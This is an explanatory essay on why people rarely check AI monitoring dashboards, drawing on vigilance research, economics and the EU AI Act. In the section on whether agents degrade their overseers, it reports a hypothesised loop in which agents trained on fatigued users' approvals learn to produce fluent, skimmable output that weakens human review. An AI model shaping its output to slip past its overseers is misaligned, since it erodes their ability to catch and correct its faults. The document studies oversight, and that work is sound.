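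When the survey asked what tool makers should improve, automated setup and deployment came first with 19%, just ahead of better monitoring of model performance with 18%. The shares for all the options again add up to 100%. Three less popular options concern what happens after a tool finds a problem: recommended fixes (12%), automated fixes (10%) and explanations of the cause (7%). Together they account for 29%, so respondents seem to want help with understanding and acting at least as much as help with setup. A tool maker that acted only on the top answer might produce a dashboard that is easy to install but still doesn't help the support manager understand or act on a value of 0.13.

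The evidence on difficulties is weaker than the percentages suggest. Only 34% of the participants, about 31 people, answered that question. According to the survey, about 70 people monitor their systems, so more than half of those who could have described a difficulty wrote nothing. They may have had no complaints, or they may have been tired of writing answers by question 22. The sample also wasn't random, and small teams may find setup harder than large companies with specialists do.

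A bigger weakness is that the survey included this question only for people who already monitor, so everyone who complained about setup had managed to get some kind of monitoring going. Their answers show that setup is unpleasant, but not whether it stops people from monitoring. The 21 or so respondents who don't monitor could have said whether a difficult tool had stopped them, but they weren't asked. Their answers could have supported either side. Some of them may have given up after struggling with a tool for a week, and others may never have considered monitoring worth an hour of their time.

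In the survey, about half of the people who don't monitor had never run into a problem with a live system, compared with a quarter of those who do. This might slightly support the view that people under-use dashboards because they gain little from them, since people without problems have less reason to monitor. But people who don't monitor are also less likely to notice problems, so some of them may have had problems without knowing it.

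If people under-used monitoring tools mainly because the tools were hard to learn, experienced people should use them more. The researchers found no sign of this, as some beginners used automated monitoring while some veterans still worked by hand. But each group was so small that the comparison could easily have missed a difference. The veterans may also lack suitable tools for their field, a problem that experience doesn't solve.

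Operational overhead, the largest group of difficulties, is also only partly about usability. It includes the effort of learning an awkward tool, but also the bills for storing logs and running extra computations, which a better interface won't reduce. People who decide that monitoring finds too little to justify this overhead are judging its value rather than how easy it is to use.

The researchers note that practitioners still struggle with well-studied problems such as drift, even though plenty of methods exist for them. They did not collect enough data to tell whether lack of awareness, immature tools, cost or something else explains this, and they leave the question to future work.

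### The work that software leaves to people

The review by Naveed and colleagues is much broader than the survey, but the two aren't fully independent because Hira Naveed led both. Its main finding is that people still do most of the configuration and investigation, which fits the usability view fairly well.

Software can respond to some problems by itself, mainly by blocking or altering an unacceptable output or by retraining the model, in ways somebody has specified in advance. Neither response would have helped the furniture shop much. A filter would have let through a polite promise of a 30-day return period unless someone had updated it with the new policy, and retraining the model would have left the old policy document in place. In the 2025 survey, about 40% of respondents said that finding and fixing a problem takes them at least three days.

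Better design might not remove this work. An investigator may have to read thirty log entries because the tool presents them badly, or because the fault lies in a document that the tool doesn't monitor. In the review, 31 sources mention the difficulty of working out which part of a system caused a fault, making it the most frequently reported challenge. None of the 94 sources covers all the parts of an AI system, from the incoming data to the effects on the business. An investigator who follows a fault beyond the monitored parts needs more data before a clearer chart can help.

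The review's other counts weaken the case that usability is the main cause. Organisational and skill gaps, which include unclear responsibility for monitoring, come up in 30 sources, about four times as many as the eight that mention results that are hard to interpret or act on. Poor alerts and badly set thresholds appear in 15, and trouble integrating tools in seven.

However, these are counts of sources, not of people who gave up on a dashboard, and 39 of the 94 sources are websites for monitoring tools. A company that sells dashboards has little reason to write that dashboards are confusing. The category of organisational and skill gaps also overlaps with usability problems. If a support manager can't use a dashboard without knowing a query language, that could be called a skill gap or a fault in the dashboard. Existing products try to close such gaps with simpler screens and setup that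 needs little programming, as the usability view recommends.

Tool makers have put a lot of work into making results easier to use. Thirty sources in the review describe something that helps people interpret results or act on them, while only ten describe anything that addresses organisational and skill gaps. This work may have succeeded, which would explain why few sources report confusing output. Alternatively, companies may build better charts because charts are easier to sell than an agreement about who answers the alerts.

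Better evaluations could help settle this, but they are scarce. Besides the nine evaluations in live production, the review found 24 offline or controlled ones. Only two of the 78 approaches or tools had a user study, in which practitioners try out the tool under controlled conditions. Most evaluations measured things like how accurately the software detects faults and how quickly it runs. The evidence is weakest for generative AI, the kind of system the furniture shop uses, because 33 of the 50 sources on it are tool websites. A company can truthfully advertise that thousands of teams use its dashboard without knowing whether anyone in those teams opened it last week, or whether a simpler version would have led them to use it again.

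## The case that human attention is the limit

Suppose the furniture shop's engineer fixes every complaint about the dashboard. It now sits inside the support inbox, loads in a second and describes each chart in a plain sentence. For five months it shows nothing unusual. By the sixth, the manager probably glances at the panel without reading it, and may do the same when a real warning appears. People who see attention as the main limit expect this with almost any screen, because someone watching a reliable system so rarely finds a problem.

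The evidence that attention is the limit is better than the evidence for usability barriers in one respect, because experimenters usually knew where the signals were and could count what people missed instead of asking what annoyed them. But the experiments involve radar, luggage and X-rays, and some findings apply to dashboards much better than others.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more and more submarines as their watches went on, despite good training and obvious motivation. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test that imitated the job. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface, one step every second. Now and then it jumped two steps, and the person watching had to report the jump. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 double jumps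 in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. At either rate, fewer than one movement in 90 was a signal.

People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In Mackworth's experiments, accuracy had fallen by about 10 percent after half an hour and kept falling more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Many later studies also found the decrement, with at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes. In Mackworth's experiments, a 30-minute break restored performance completely and a telephone message in the middle of the watch sharply improved it, but warning people to expect more signals at a certain point had no effect.

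People do catch fewer signals the longer they watch, but the decline is smaller than its reputation suggests. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces curves from three laboratories. In one, detection fell from about 85% of signals to about 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to slightly above 50%.

Psychologists still disagree about what goes wrong. The watcher may get worse at telling a signal from an ordinary movement (lower sensitivity), or may want to be surer before reporting one (a stricter criterion). The usual measure of sensitivity is

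$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of signals the watcher reports, $F$ is the share of ordinary movements they wrongly report, and $z$ converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Suppose a watcher begins with 84% hits and 16% false alarms, and an hour later has 69% hits and 7% false alarms. Sensitivity is 1 − (−1) = 2 at the start and 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2 at the end. The watcher sees as well as before but has become more reluctant to speak up.

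Many studies show this pattern, and the National Academies suggest that people may simply be learning how rare the signals are. Other studies find a true loss of sensitivity. The difference matters for design because a clearer chart mostly helps with sensitivity. If the manager can read the drift line but no longer believes that a rise means anything, redrawing the line won't help much.

*The vigilance decrement* also discusses a simpler possibility, which two researchers raised in 1963, that the watcher may stop attending to the display for a while. In the laboratory this means looking away or daydreaming, and with a dashboard it can mean not opening it for months.

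### Watching and visiting

The clock test fits a programmer who stares at an agent's live log for an hour, but it fits the support manager badly, because a two-minute visit ends long before the decrement sets in. The test's signal, a double jump, is also gone in a second, while the outdated returns policy stays in the traces for weeks. If each visit gave the manager an independent 50% chance of spotting the policy, five visits would give a 97% chance. But the visits aren't independent, because someone who decides on Monday that 0.13 is normal will probably decide the same on Tuesday.

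Experiments with many signal sources are more like monitoring a dashboard. The National Academies describe some where people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours. Their performance hardly declined, but they missed signals throughout. In another experiment, with only three displays, performance declined unusually steeply, so the effect of complexity is unclear. According to the same chapter, people catch more signals, and keep catching them, when the signals are stronger or last longer. So the strongest version of the attention view, that people fail no matter how good the screen is, goes too far even for laboratory tasks.

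### Why people miss rare things

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a rough imitation of baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It applies to dashboards better than the vigilance decrement does, because each picture is a separate search, a bit like a visit to a dashboard.

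Cox (2026) explains in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that people searching for rare things typically report fewer false alarms and fewer real targets. This suggests that they want stronger evidence and also give up sooner when they have found nothing. An example of giving up sooner is a manager who sees a green error rate and closes the dashboard before reaching the drift line.

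Experts miss rare things too. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) compared how specialists read the same breast X-rays in ordinary clinical work and in a session where cancers were common. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session, according to a summary, *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The effect can be even larger for very rare targets. In a luggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Serious faults in a decent AI agent could easily be that rare.

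Some of these misses may be slips. In one set of experiments, psychologists let people correct their last answer, and many caught their own mistakes, which suggests they had pressed the button too quickly. A manager reading a dashboard is under less time pressure, but nothing prompts them to look again.

Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways to reduce the effect, including having people answer more slowly or search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one method helped people detect more rare targets. It gave them short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they were told whether they were right. These bursts also led to more false alarms. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* compares them to a booster shot that works "at least for a while".

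The shop could try this with invented conversations. Suppose the manager reads 200 conversations a week and one contains a serious fault, a prevalence of 0.5%. Adding ten invented conversations with faults would raise the prevalence to about 5%, which is still low enough for people to miss a lot. A warm-up of 20 conversations, with faults in half of them and the answers shown immediately, would be closer to what worked in the laboratory. It is an open question whether this works for reading text, and it would help only with faults that somebody thought to invent.

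### Complacency about automation

Support managers usually have other work to do while they monitor an AI system. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of people supervising automated systems and found that they monitor poorly when manual tasks compete for their attention. Researchers call this automation complacency. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't cure it. Neglecting a reliable system to answer a waiting customer can be a sensible choice, even though the word "complacency" implies fault.

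According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, experiments have established that returning control to the operator from time to time can prevent complacency. At the shop, staff might answer all return requests themselves on Tuesday afternoons. They would soon hear from a customer whom the agent had promised 30 days, and would find the fault without opening the dashboard.

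Evidence from the use of coding agents gives the complacency account mixed support. Programmers often approve actions without looking closely, as the account predicts, but Anthropic's records suggest that experienced users watch differently rather than simply less.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) based an argument about design on these weaknesses. Engineers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, but then leave people the tasks they couldn't automate, mainly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge was writing about process plants and aircraft, but most of the argument applies to any system that works nearly all the time.

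- People can't watch effectively for unlikely faults for more than about half an hour, so an automatic alarm has to do it. Then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks, and people won't watch the alarm closely either if it has worked for a long time.
- Making people keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.
- If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the person can't check each decision as it happens. They can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.
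- Taking over requires skills that fade without use. It also requires a feel for what the process is doing. Manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it, and someone called in by an alarm has no such time.

Her argument is weakest where it relies on the half-hour limit. She calls monitoring for unlikely faults "humanly impossible", but watchers in the laboratory still caught half or more of the signals after an hour or two. Her points about skill don't depend on that limit. She reports a concern that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills they had gained by hand, which the next generation wouldn't have. The same could happen at the shop. A manager who spent years handling returns will recognise a wrong promise when they read one, but a manager who joined after the shop adopted the agent may never have handled a return.

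Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond recovery. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". A language model's failure is not obvious when it gives a wrong answer in the same courteous tone as a right one.

Bainbridge's remedies include hands-on work in each shift, practice on simulators, and displays that show target values next to actual ones. She doubted that displays would be enough, since an operator who thinks failure very unlikely won't watch the screen. NASA training slides present a more hopeful view. According to the slides, more automation brings bigger problems when it fails, but transparency, meaning displays that help people understand what the automation is doing, can reduce those problems. The two views are partly compatible, because transparency can help someone who has already been called to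 the screen, and Bainbridge doubted that they would be looking at it before then.

### Do AI agents make their overseers worse?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that agents produce more text than people can follow, ask for approval so often that people stop reading the requests, and take away the practice people need to stay able to judge the results. They think better tools can help but can't make up for a reviewer's fatigue or lack of the right skills. The table shows their six groups of remedies, with added examples from the furniture shop.

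| Remedy | Possible use at the furniture shop |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The manager writes down what the refund should be before seeing the agent's decision |
| Better choice of decisions | The agent pays small refunds alone and asks about large ones |
| Measuring the reviewer | The engineer plants known errors and counts how many the manager catches |
| Training | Staff regularly answer customers without the agent |
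| Breaks and rotation | Staff take turns at reviewing |
| Role design | The reviewer has no target for closing cases quickly |

This is a position paper, so it reports no new experiment, and the support for its claims varies. The claim that people take shortcuts rests partly on interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, of which Passi was also an author. Mitchell and colleagues support the claim that skills fade by citing research on endoscopists who had worked with AI and on people who wrote essays with a chatbot. Those studies concern people who use AI to do a task, so they don't show that overseeing an AI makes people worse at overseeing it, and someone who reads traces every day might well get better at it. The paper's evidence that supervising coding agents is boring comes partly from blog posts and a Reddit thread, which show that some people feel this way but not how many.

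The most original part of the argument is a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training could favour agents that write that way, which would make oversight even worse. The mechanism is plausible, since other research has found that people prefer chatbots that agree with them. But Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and give no case in which anyone has observed all of it.

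Those who see human attention as the limit argue that people can't be expected to adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions. They also argue that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. This is a fair reason for worry, but it doesn't settle the matter, because faster improvement could also mean fewer faults to catch.

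Some remedies are better supported than others. Breaks worked in Mackworth's experiments, and airport security already projects fake threats into X-ray images to test screeners. Bainbridge objected to making a computer fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. Planted errors can avoid this problem if the software reveals each one right after the manager answers and never sends it to a customer. The paper also proposes two new remedies, which are to track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise and whether an agent's style changes as its reviewers tire. It acknowledges that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike systems that make them think harder.

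Most of these remedies are meant for people who are already reviewing the dashboard. Breaks do little for a manager who looks at it for two minutes a week. Rotation could help more because newcomers haven't yet learned to expect flat lines, though they also know less about what normal readings look like.

### Letting software do the watching

If attention is the limit, the obvious remedy is to stop asking people to watch. Bainbridge reached this conclusion about rare faults in 1983, arguing that a computer that can work out what the values should be can also compare them with the actual values and sound the alarm. Software can check thousands of conversations without lapses in attention. Language models can now also check things that are hard to capture in a fixed rule, such as whether a reply contradicts the returns policy.

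Automated monitoring also makes the remaining human work easier. Suppose ten of the shop's 10,000 conversations contain a serious fault. A checker that catches 90% of the faults and wrongly flags 1% of the sound conversations would send the manager about 109 conversations, nine of them faulty. About one in 12 of the conversations the manager reads would then contain a fault, up from one in 1,000. People still miss a fair number of faults at that rate, and the tenth fault never reaches the manager, but without the checker nobody would have read all 10,000 conversations carefully.

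The standard objection is that someone must still check the monitoring software, which is the problem Bainbridge raised about broken alarms. If the software crashes, the manager sees an empty list of flagged conversations, just as in a week with no problems. If a second program checks the first, someone must then check the second.

But making sure the checker works takes far less attention than doing its job. The engineer can send the checker one known bad conversation every morning and have separate software raise an alarm if it isn't flagged. Someone can also read a small random sample of the conversations that the checker passed. A monthly sample of 30 is short enough to read properly and will catch common errors, but it will usually miss a fault that affects one conversation in 1,000.

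Errors that the checker and the agent share are harder to find. If both consult the same outdated policy document, the checker will approve every promise of a 30-day return, and the morning test will still pass because it tests for something else. A second AI from another company wouldn't help if it read the same document. Like a simple filter, the checker can catch this error only after someone gives it the new policy.

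## The case that low payoff and unassigned responsibility matter more

A manager may stop opening a dashboard because they think the twenty minutes would be better spent answering customers, even if they have no complaint about its design and no trouble concentrating. They may be right. Economists call this rational inattention. People have limited attention, so they ignore information when they expect to gain more by attending to something else.

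Checking a dashboard may not be worth anyone's time. Or checking it may be well worthwhile for the company and its customers, but the employee who would do it gains nothing because it isn't their job. A simple calculation helps to tell these cases apart.

### How often it pays to look

Suppose each check costs $c$ dollars, mostly in staff time. Faults arrive at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per day, and each one costs $\ell$ dollars for every day that it goes unnoticed. If someone checks every $T$ days, the checks cost $c/T$ per day. A fault that arrives between two checks waits $T/2$ days on average for the next one, so unnoticed faults cost $\lambda \ell T/2$ per day. The total daily cost is

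$$C(T) = \frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda \ell T}{2}$$

Rarer checks make the first term smaller and the second larger. The sum is lowest where its slope, $-c/T^2 + \lambda\ell/2$, is zero, which gives

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda \ell}}$$

If a check costs the furniture shop $20, a fault arrives every 100 days on average ($\lambda = 0.01$) and an unnoticed fault costs $1,000 a day, the best interval between checks is two days. The shop then loses $10 a day to checking and $10 a day to faults. Checking daily would cost $25 a day in total, checking weekly about $38 and checking monthly about $151. A slightly wrong interval therefore adds little cost compared with neglect.

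This assumes that the dashboard can show every fault. If it can show only a quarter of them, the rate of faults that checking can catch falls to 0.0025 a day, and the best interval between checks doubles to four days.

If the dashboard instead showed every fault, but the manager had an independent one-in-four chance of catching each one at every visit, the average fault would last $3.5T$ days and the best interval between visits would shrink to about 18 hours. Overlooked faults are therefore a reason to open the dashboard more often or have someone else look as well, whereas faults the dashboard can't show are a reason to open it less often.

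### When other people bear the loss

The team that runs an AI system often bears only part of the damage. Customers lose money on a wrong promise, and another department may deal with the complaints. If the shop's team bears a quarter of the loss, an unnoticed fault costs it $250 a day, and its best interval between checks is eight days.

| Faults the dashboard can show | Share of the loss the team bears | Team's best interval |
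|---|---|---|
| All | All | 2 days |
| A quarter | All | 4 days |
| A quarter | A quarter | 8 days |

A team that counts only its own losses is right to check the dashboard every eight days. If customers' losses count too, it should check every four days, so the team is under-using the dashboard from society's point of view but not from its own. Checking every two days would be too often by either standard, because the dashboard doesn't show enough to justify it.

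The mismatch does modest harm in this example. Counting everyone's losses from the faults that the dashboard can show, checking every four days costs $10 a day and checking every eight days costs $12.50. But the shop's engineer hadn't checked for about two months. With this dashboard, 60 days would be the best interval only if the person deciding bore less than half a percent of the loss. That would be strange for a company, but it is realistic for a salaried employee whose job description doesn't mention the agent. Splitting the loss between teams can explain infrequent checks, but a two-month gap makes sense only if the person deciding has almost no responsibility for the loss.

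A team can also reasonably never check the dashboard if someone else will find the faults soon enough. Suppose customer complaints reveal every fault after $D$ days. The faults present at any moment are those that began in the last $D$ days, so there are $\lambda D$ of them on average, and a check ends each one an average of $D/2$ days early. The check therefore saves $\lambda \ell D^2/2$, which is more than $c$ only if $D$ is longer than $T^*$. A team whose best interval is eight days, and whose customers complain within a week, has no reason to open the dashboard. Relying on complaints would work badly for the outdated returns policy, though, because customers discover the false promise only when they try to return something after the first 14 days.

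### Guessing what a check is worth

Nobody at the shop knows how often faults occur, and an engineer who gives up on the dashboard after two weeks of flat lines has learned little about the rate. If a visible fault arrives every 100 days on average, the chance of seeing none in two weeks is $e^{-0.14}$, or 87%. The chance of seeing none in 300 days is about 5%.

The cost of an unnoticed fault is also hard to estimate. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, ten sources mention that it is difficult to connect technical measurements with business results, and only three offer help with it. Sales may fall because of a bad agent, the season or a competitor's discount. Few evaluations of monitoring tools take place in live use, and some of the most attractive figures come from sellers. For example, the review cites a claim by Sentry, which sells monitoring software, that its product makes resolving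 incidents 20–30% faster. A manager who doubts such figures is weighing an uncertain benefit against twenty minutes that will definitely be lost.

People seem to respond to stakes they can see. For example, programmers check an agent's work more closely for a large system than for a prototype. This supports the payoff view, but it doesn't show that they check the right amount, especially when the person at risk is a customer they will never meet.

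### Avoiding bad news

The calculation above covers only whether information is useful, but information can also be unpleasant. In *The ostrich effect*, Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009) argue that people look less when they expect bad news, even if looking takes almost no effort.

In their model, an investor hears how the stock market has done and then decides whether to look up their own portfolio now or later. Looking makes the news feel stronger, by a factor of $1 + \alpha$. It also gets the investor used to their new level of wealth immediately. An investor who doesn't look adjusts only partly, which leaves a share $\theta$ of the news to feel later. Let $p$ be the gain or loss that the investor expects. Leaving out risk aversion, which the full model includes, looking is worth $(1+\alpha)p$ now and nothing later, while not looking is worth $p$ now and $\theta p$ later. The advantage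 of looking is

$$(1+\alpha)p - (p + \theta p) = (\alpha - \theta)p$$

If $\alpha$ is larger than $\theta$, looking is attractive after good news and painful after bad news, so investors should log in more often when the market rises. Usability can't easily explain such a pattern, because the website and password are the same on good days and bad days.

Karlsson and colleagues found in two sets of daily records that people checked their investments more often when the market was up. The first set covered Swedes who could choose how to invest part of their state pension, with about 10,900 logins on an average day between 2002 and 2004. After excluding logins used to change investments, the researchers found 120 to 140 more logins, an increase of just over 1%, for each percentage point the stock index stood above its average over the previous four days. The second set came from Vanguard, an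 American investment company, with about 417,000 logins a day between 2006 and mid-2008. There, the same rise went with 18,000 to 23,000 more logins, or roughly 4–6%.

In *Financial Attention*, Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) analysed 100,000 individual Vanguard retirement accounts in 2007 and 2008, choosing people who received no paper statements and so had to log in to see their balance. Logins fell by 9.5% on the day after a market decline, and by about 4% when an index of expected market volatility rose by ten points. People who held only bonds logged in more when shares fell, which makes sense if the others were avoiding bad news about their own money.

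Over the two years, the median investor also logged in on far more days (36) than they traded (one). If people looked only to make decisions, most of those visits would be hard to explain. Loewenstein and Stewart found that investors pay disproportionate attention to good news they already know about their shares, so they seem to enjoy looking even when they learn nothing. *The Ostrich in Us*, a working paper on bank logins and spending, reports that people similarly check their bank accounts less when they carry more consumer debt and more when a balance goes from negative to positive.

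Sicherman and colleagues also found exceptions. Market falls of more than about 3% in a day can bring investors back to their accounts, and many logged in during the crash of late 2008 although they must have expected to see losses. They also mention a smaller study of survey respondents with mixed results. And logins dropped by only 9.5%, so most of the checking continued.

Karlsson and colleagues suggest that the effect extends to business, for example to an executive who puts off investigating warning signs about a deal. The furniture shop's engineer could put off reading the traces after an angry complaint for the same reason, particularly if the engineer wrote the agent's instructions. A team could test this by comparing its dashboard logins on the days after complaints with its logins on ordinary days. The comparison with investors is imperfect, because people enjoy watching a pension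 grow but hardly anyone enjoys a flat error line as much, so they have little reason to open a dashboard on good days. Avoidance is also more harmful at the shop. Investors who look away in a falling market trade less, which may keep them from panic selling, but the agent keeps making false promises until someone stops it.

### One clinic, one assigned reader

The support manager might open the dashboard more often if checking it were clearly their job. The best evidence on this comes from a study of an addiction treatment dashboard at a clinic in Madison, Wisconsin (Mares, Gustafson and colleagues, 2016, *Implementing an mHealth system for substance use disorders in primary care*). Patients used a phone app called Seva, which offered a discussion board, exercises for coping with cravings and a weekly health survey. Clinicians could log in to a web page that plotted each patient's survey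 answers over time and showed relapses.

A reported relapse is much easier to interpret than a drift value of 0.13. Over 11 months, some of the 17 clinicians with access used the page far more than others.

| Clinicians | Average number of days logged in |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 9 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 71.7 |

Three people accounted for about 87% of the login days. The heaviest user was a behavioural health clinician whom the clinic had assigned to check the page and tell colleagues about anything that needed action. The other two belonged to the research team. Everyone had the same page and the same login, so the design alone can't explain why these three opened it about three times a fortnight and the rest hardly at all. But the clinic didn't choose the clinician at random, and all three may have been unusually keen from the start.

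The low counts also don't prove that the other 14 clinicians under-used the dashboard. The clinic had settled on having a few people check once or twice a week and share what they found. One clinician who didn't use the page relied on those colleagues to pass on worrying posts. If everyone had logged in as often as the assigned reader, they would mostly have spent that time reading the same relapse reports.

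Having one reader made the clinic vulnerable to staff changes. The assigned clinician left, and so did a nurse who had set up email alerts for relapses. One of the clinicians on the research team went on maternity leave. The clinic then depended more on two researchers who were already reading the patients' discussion board every day. Mares and colleagues recommend naming replacements in advance.

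The patients, who used the app for their own recovery, logged in far more regularly than the doctors. In roughly the second 20 weeks, between 70% and 92% of them logged in each week, typically on more than five days. The comparison is imperfect because the patients' side of the system had different features, but they had much more to gain from opening it than a busy doctor did.

AI teams often have no one assigned to read the dashboard, and software does little to change that. Naveed and colleagues' list of open problems includes how to divide monitoring between teams and who must act on a finding.

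### What the EU AI Act asks of deployers

A law could make someone responsible. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for organisations that use "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems for remote biometric identification and software that screens job applicants. The furniture shop's agent would almost certainly not count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the text of the deployers' duties. They must:

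- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in it;
- monitor how the system operates, on the basis of the developer's instructions for use;
- inform the developer or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use, if they have reason to think that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights;
- keep the automatically generated logs that they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

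Developers must also make such oversight possible. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must supply the system in a form that lets overseers notice anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe responsibility for this bias as divided asymmetrically between developers and deployers. This division matters for dashboards because a developer can put a warning on the screen but can't give the deployer's staff time to read it.

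These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as the two above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Most systems in use before those dates will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, although developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Many existing dashboards could therefore remain exempt for years.

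### Whether a legal duty makes people look

Neither article sets a minimum number of checks. Deployers must monitor according to the instructions for use, so the frequency depends largely on what the developer writes there. A developer might ask for daily reviews to avoid blame, or for very little monitoring so it can sell the product as easy to use. The Commission is due to issue guidelines on deployers' duties, which could clarify how often they must check. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance meet the monitoring duty by following those rules.

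A deployer could therefore install a tool, store the logs automatically and write a name in a policy document without anyone opening the dashboard. An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. The article recommends keeping evidence of a named reviewer, what would make that person intervene, whom they would contact and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. This is a practitioner's impression, not a count, but it is plausible because an inspector can check a chart much more easily than whether someone regularly reviews the system.

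A fine for having no monitoring tool gives the shop a reason to buy one but doesn't change how often it's worth checking. A penalty that grows with the time a fault goes unnoticed does, because it raises the team's share of the loss. Under the checking formula, raising that share from a quarter to the whole would shorten the best interval between checks from eight days to four.

Legal duties can also give people a reason not to look at a dashboard. A deployer that finds a serious risk has to report it and suspend a system that may be earning money, but if it never opens the dashboard, it may never have "reason to consider" that there is a risk. The separate duty to monitor should prevent this, but only if the authorities can find out whether anyone looked. Access logs would help, though if a rule only counted logins, people would probably make many very short visits.

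The duties haven't begun, so nobody can yet compare how often deployers check their dashboards before and after. The addiction clinics are a small example of how people react to legal pressure. Before the launch, clinicians at the three clinics worried that they would be liable if a patient wrote about suicide and nobody answered, and one said, "I could lose my license." None of the clinics wanted to be responsible for monitoring. In Madison, the two researchers agreed to read the discussion board daily and contact the clinic when necessary, and a year later the clinicians no longer worried about liability.

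Fear of liability did lead to daily reading in this case, but a research project supplied the readers from outside the clinic. A clinic without such help might have hired someone, added the task to a nurse's day or decided not to offer the app. The clinicians could also vividly imagine what they might miss, such as a suicidal patient. A deployer worried about an abstract duty to "monitor" may settle for paperwork more readily.

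### Usability is part of the calculation

People who blame poor usability can accept this arithmetic and still disagree with the conclusion, because much of the $20 cost of a check may come from bad design, such as a separate login or a trace with thirty entries to read. Clinicians who didn't open the Seva page blamed their workflow, and before the launch one had said, "Don't make me log in to another system." The clinic appointed a few readers partly because logging in was a nuisance for everyone else. Putting the page inside the patient record might have made designated readers unnecessary.

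Some of what looks like low payoff is a fault in the display, because unclear signals make checking the dashboard less useful. If the dashboard shows only a quarter of the faults because it plots one total instead of listing topics, better charts could shorten the best interval between checks from four days to two.

Because of the square root in the formula, changing either the cost of a check or the team's share of the loss has a less than proportional effect on the best interval. Halving the cost shortens the interval by only 29%, and to get the team with an eight-day interval to check every two days, a designer would have to cut the cost from $20 to $1.25. Making the team bear four times as much of the loss only halves the interval. So the formula doesn't support one explanation over the other. The stronger argument for the payoff view is that an employee's share of the loss can be practically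 zero, and then even a one-minute check isn't worth making.

Setup effort works differently because the shop pays for it only once. Suppose installing the dashboard costs $2,000 and, without it, complaints reveal each fault after 14 days. Counting everyone's losses, a dashboard that shows a quarter of the faults saves $25 a day if someone checks it every four days, so it recovers its cost in 80 days. The team that bears a quarter of the loss and checks every eight days saves only $3.75 a day, so it needs almost a year and a half to recover the cost. A simpler installation costing $500 would shorten that to about four and a half months. This could decide whether the team installs a dashboard at all, but it wouldn't change how often the dashboard is worth checking afterwards.

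## Does easier setup lead to more use?

Suppose the vendor of the furniture shop's agent simplifies setup so that new customers only have to press one button to fill the dashboard with data. The three explanations of under-use predict different results.

If poor usability is the main cause, many more shops should install the dashboard and keep opening it, because their staff already wanted to monitor the agent. If attention is the limit, installations should rise, and visits should rise too until managers have seen months of flat lines and come to expect nothing. If low benefit and a lack of assigned responsibility matter more, little should change. Easier setup might persuade a few hesitant shops to install the dashboard, but a manager who gains nothing from checking the agent has no reason to use it, however easy it is.

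Parental controls are a useful consumer comparison because they are optional oversight tools that someone has to set up. They have become quicker to activate in recent years, and many people have measured how widely they are used.

### How many parents use the controls

The main American figures come from surveys that the polling company Ipsos ran for the Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit whose members include Apple, Google and TikTok. The institute published them in *Parental Controls for Online Safety are Underutilized, New Study Finds* (2025) and *New Fosi Research* (2026). *Majority of Australian parents don't use parental controls* (Gosby, 2025) reports a similar survey of over 1,000 Australian parents. For single apps, *Fewer than 1% of parents use social media tools* (Tenbarge, 2024) gives company figures taken from letters to the US Senate. The California State Assembly's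 *Online Safety Controls* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, gives an older estimate for Instagram.

| Date and place | What counts as use | Share | Who paid for or supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 2025, US | Any control on a child's smartphone | 47% | TikTok and the Entertainment Software Association |
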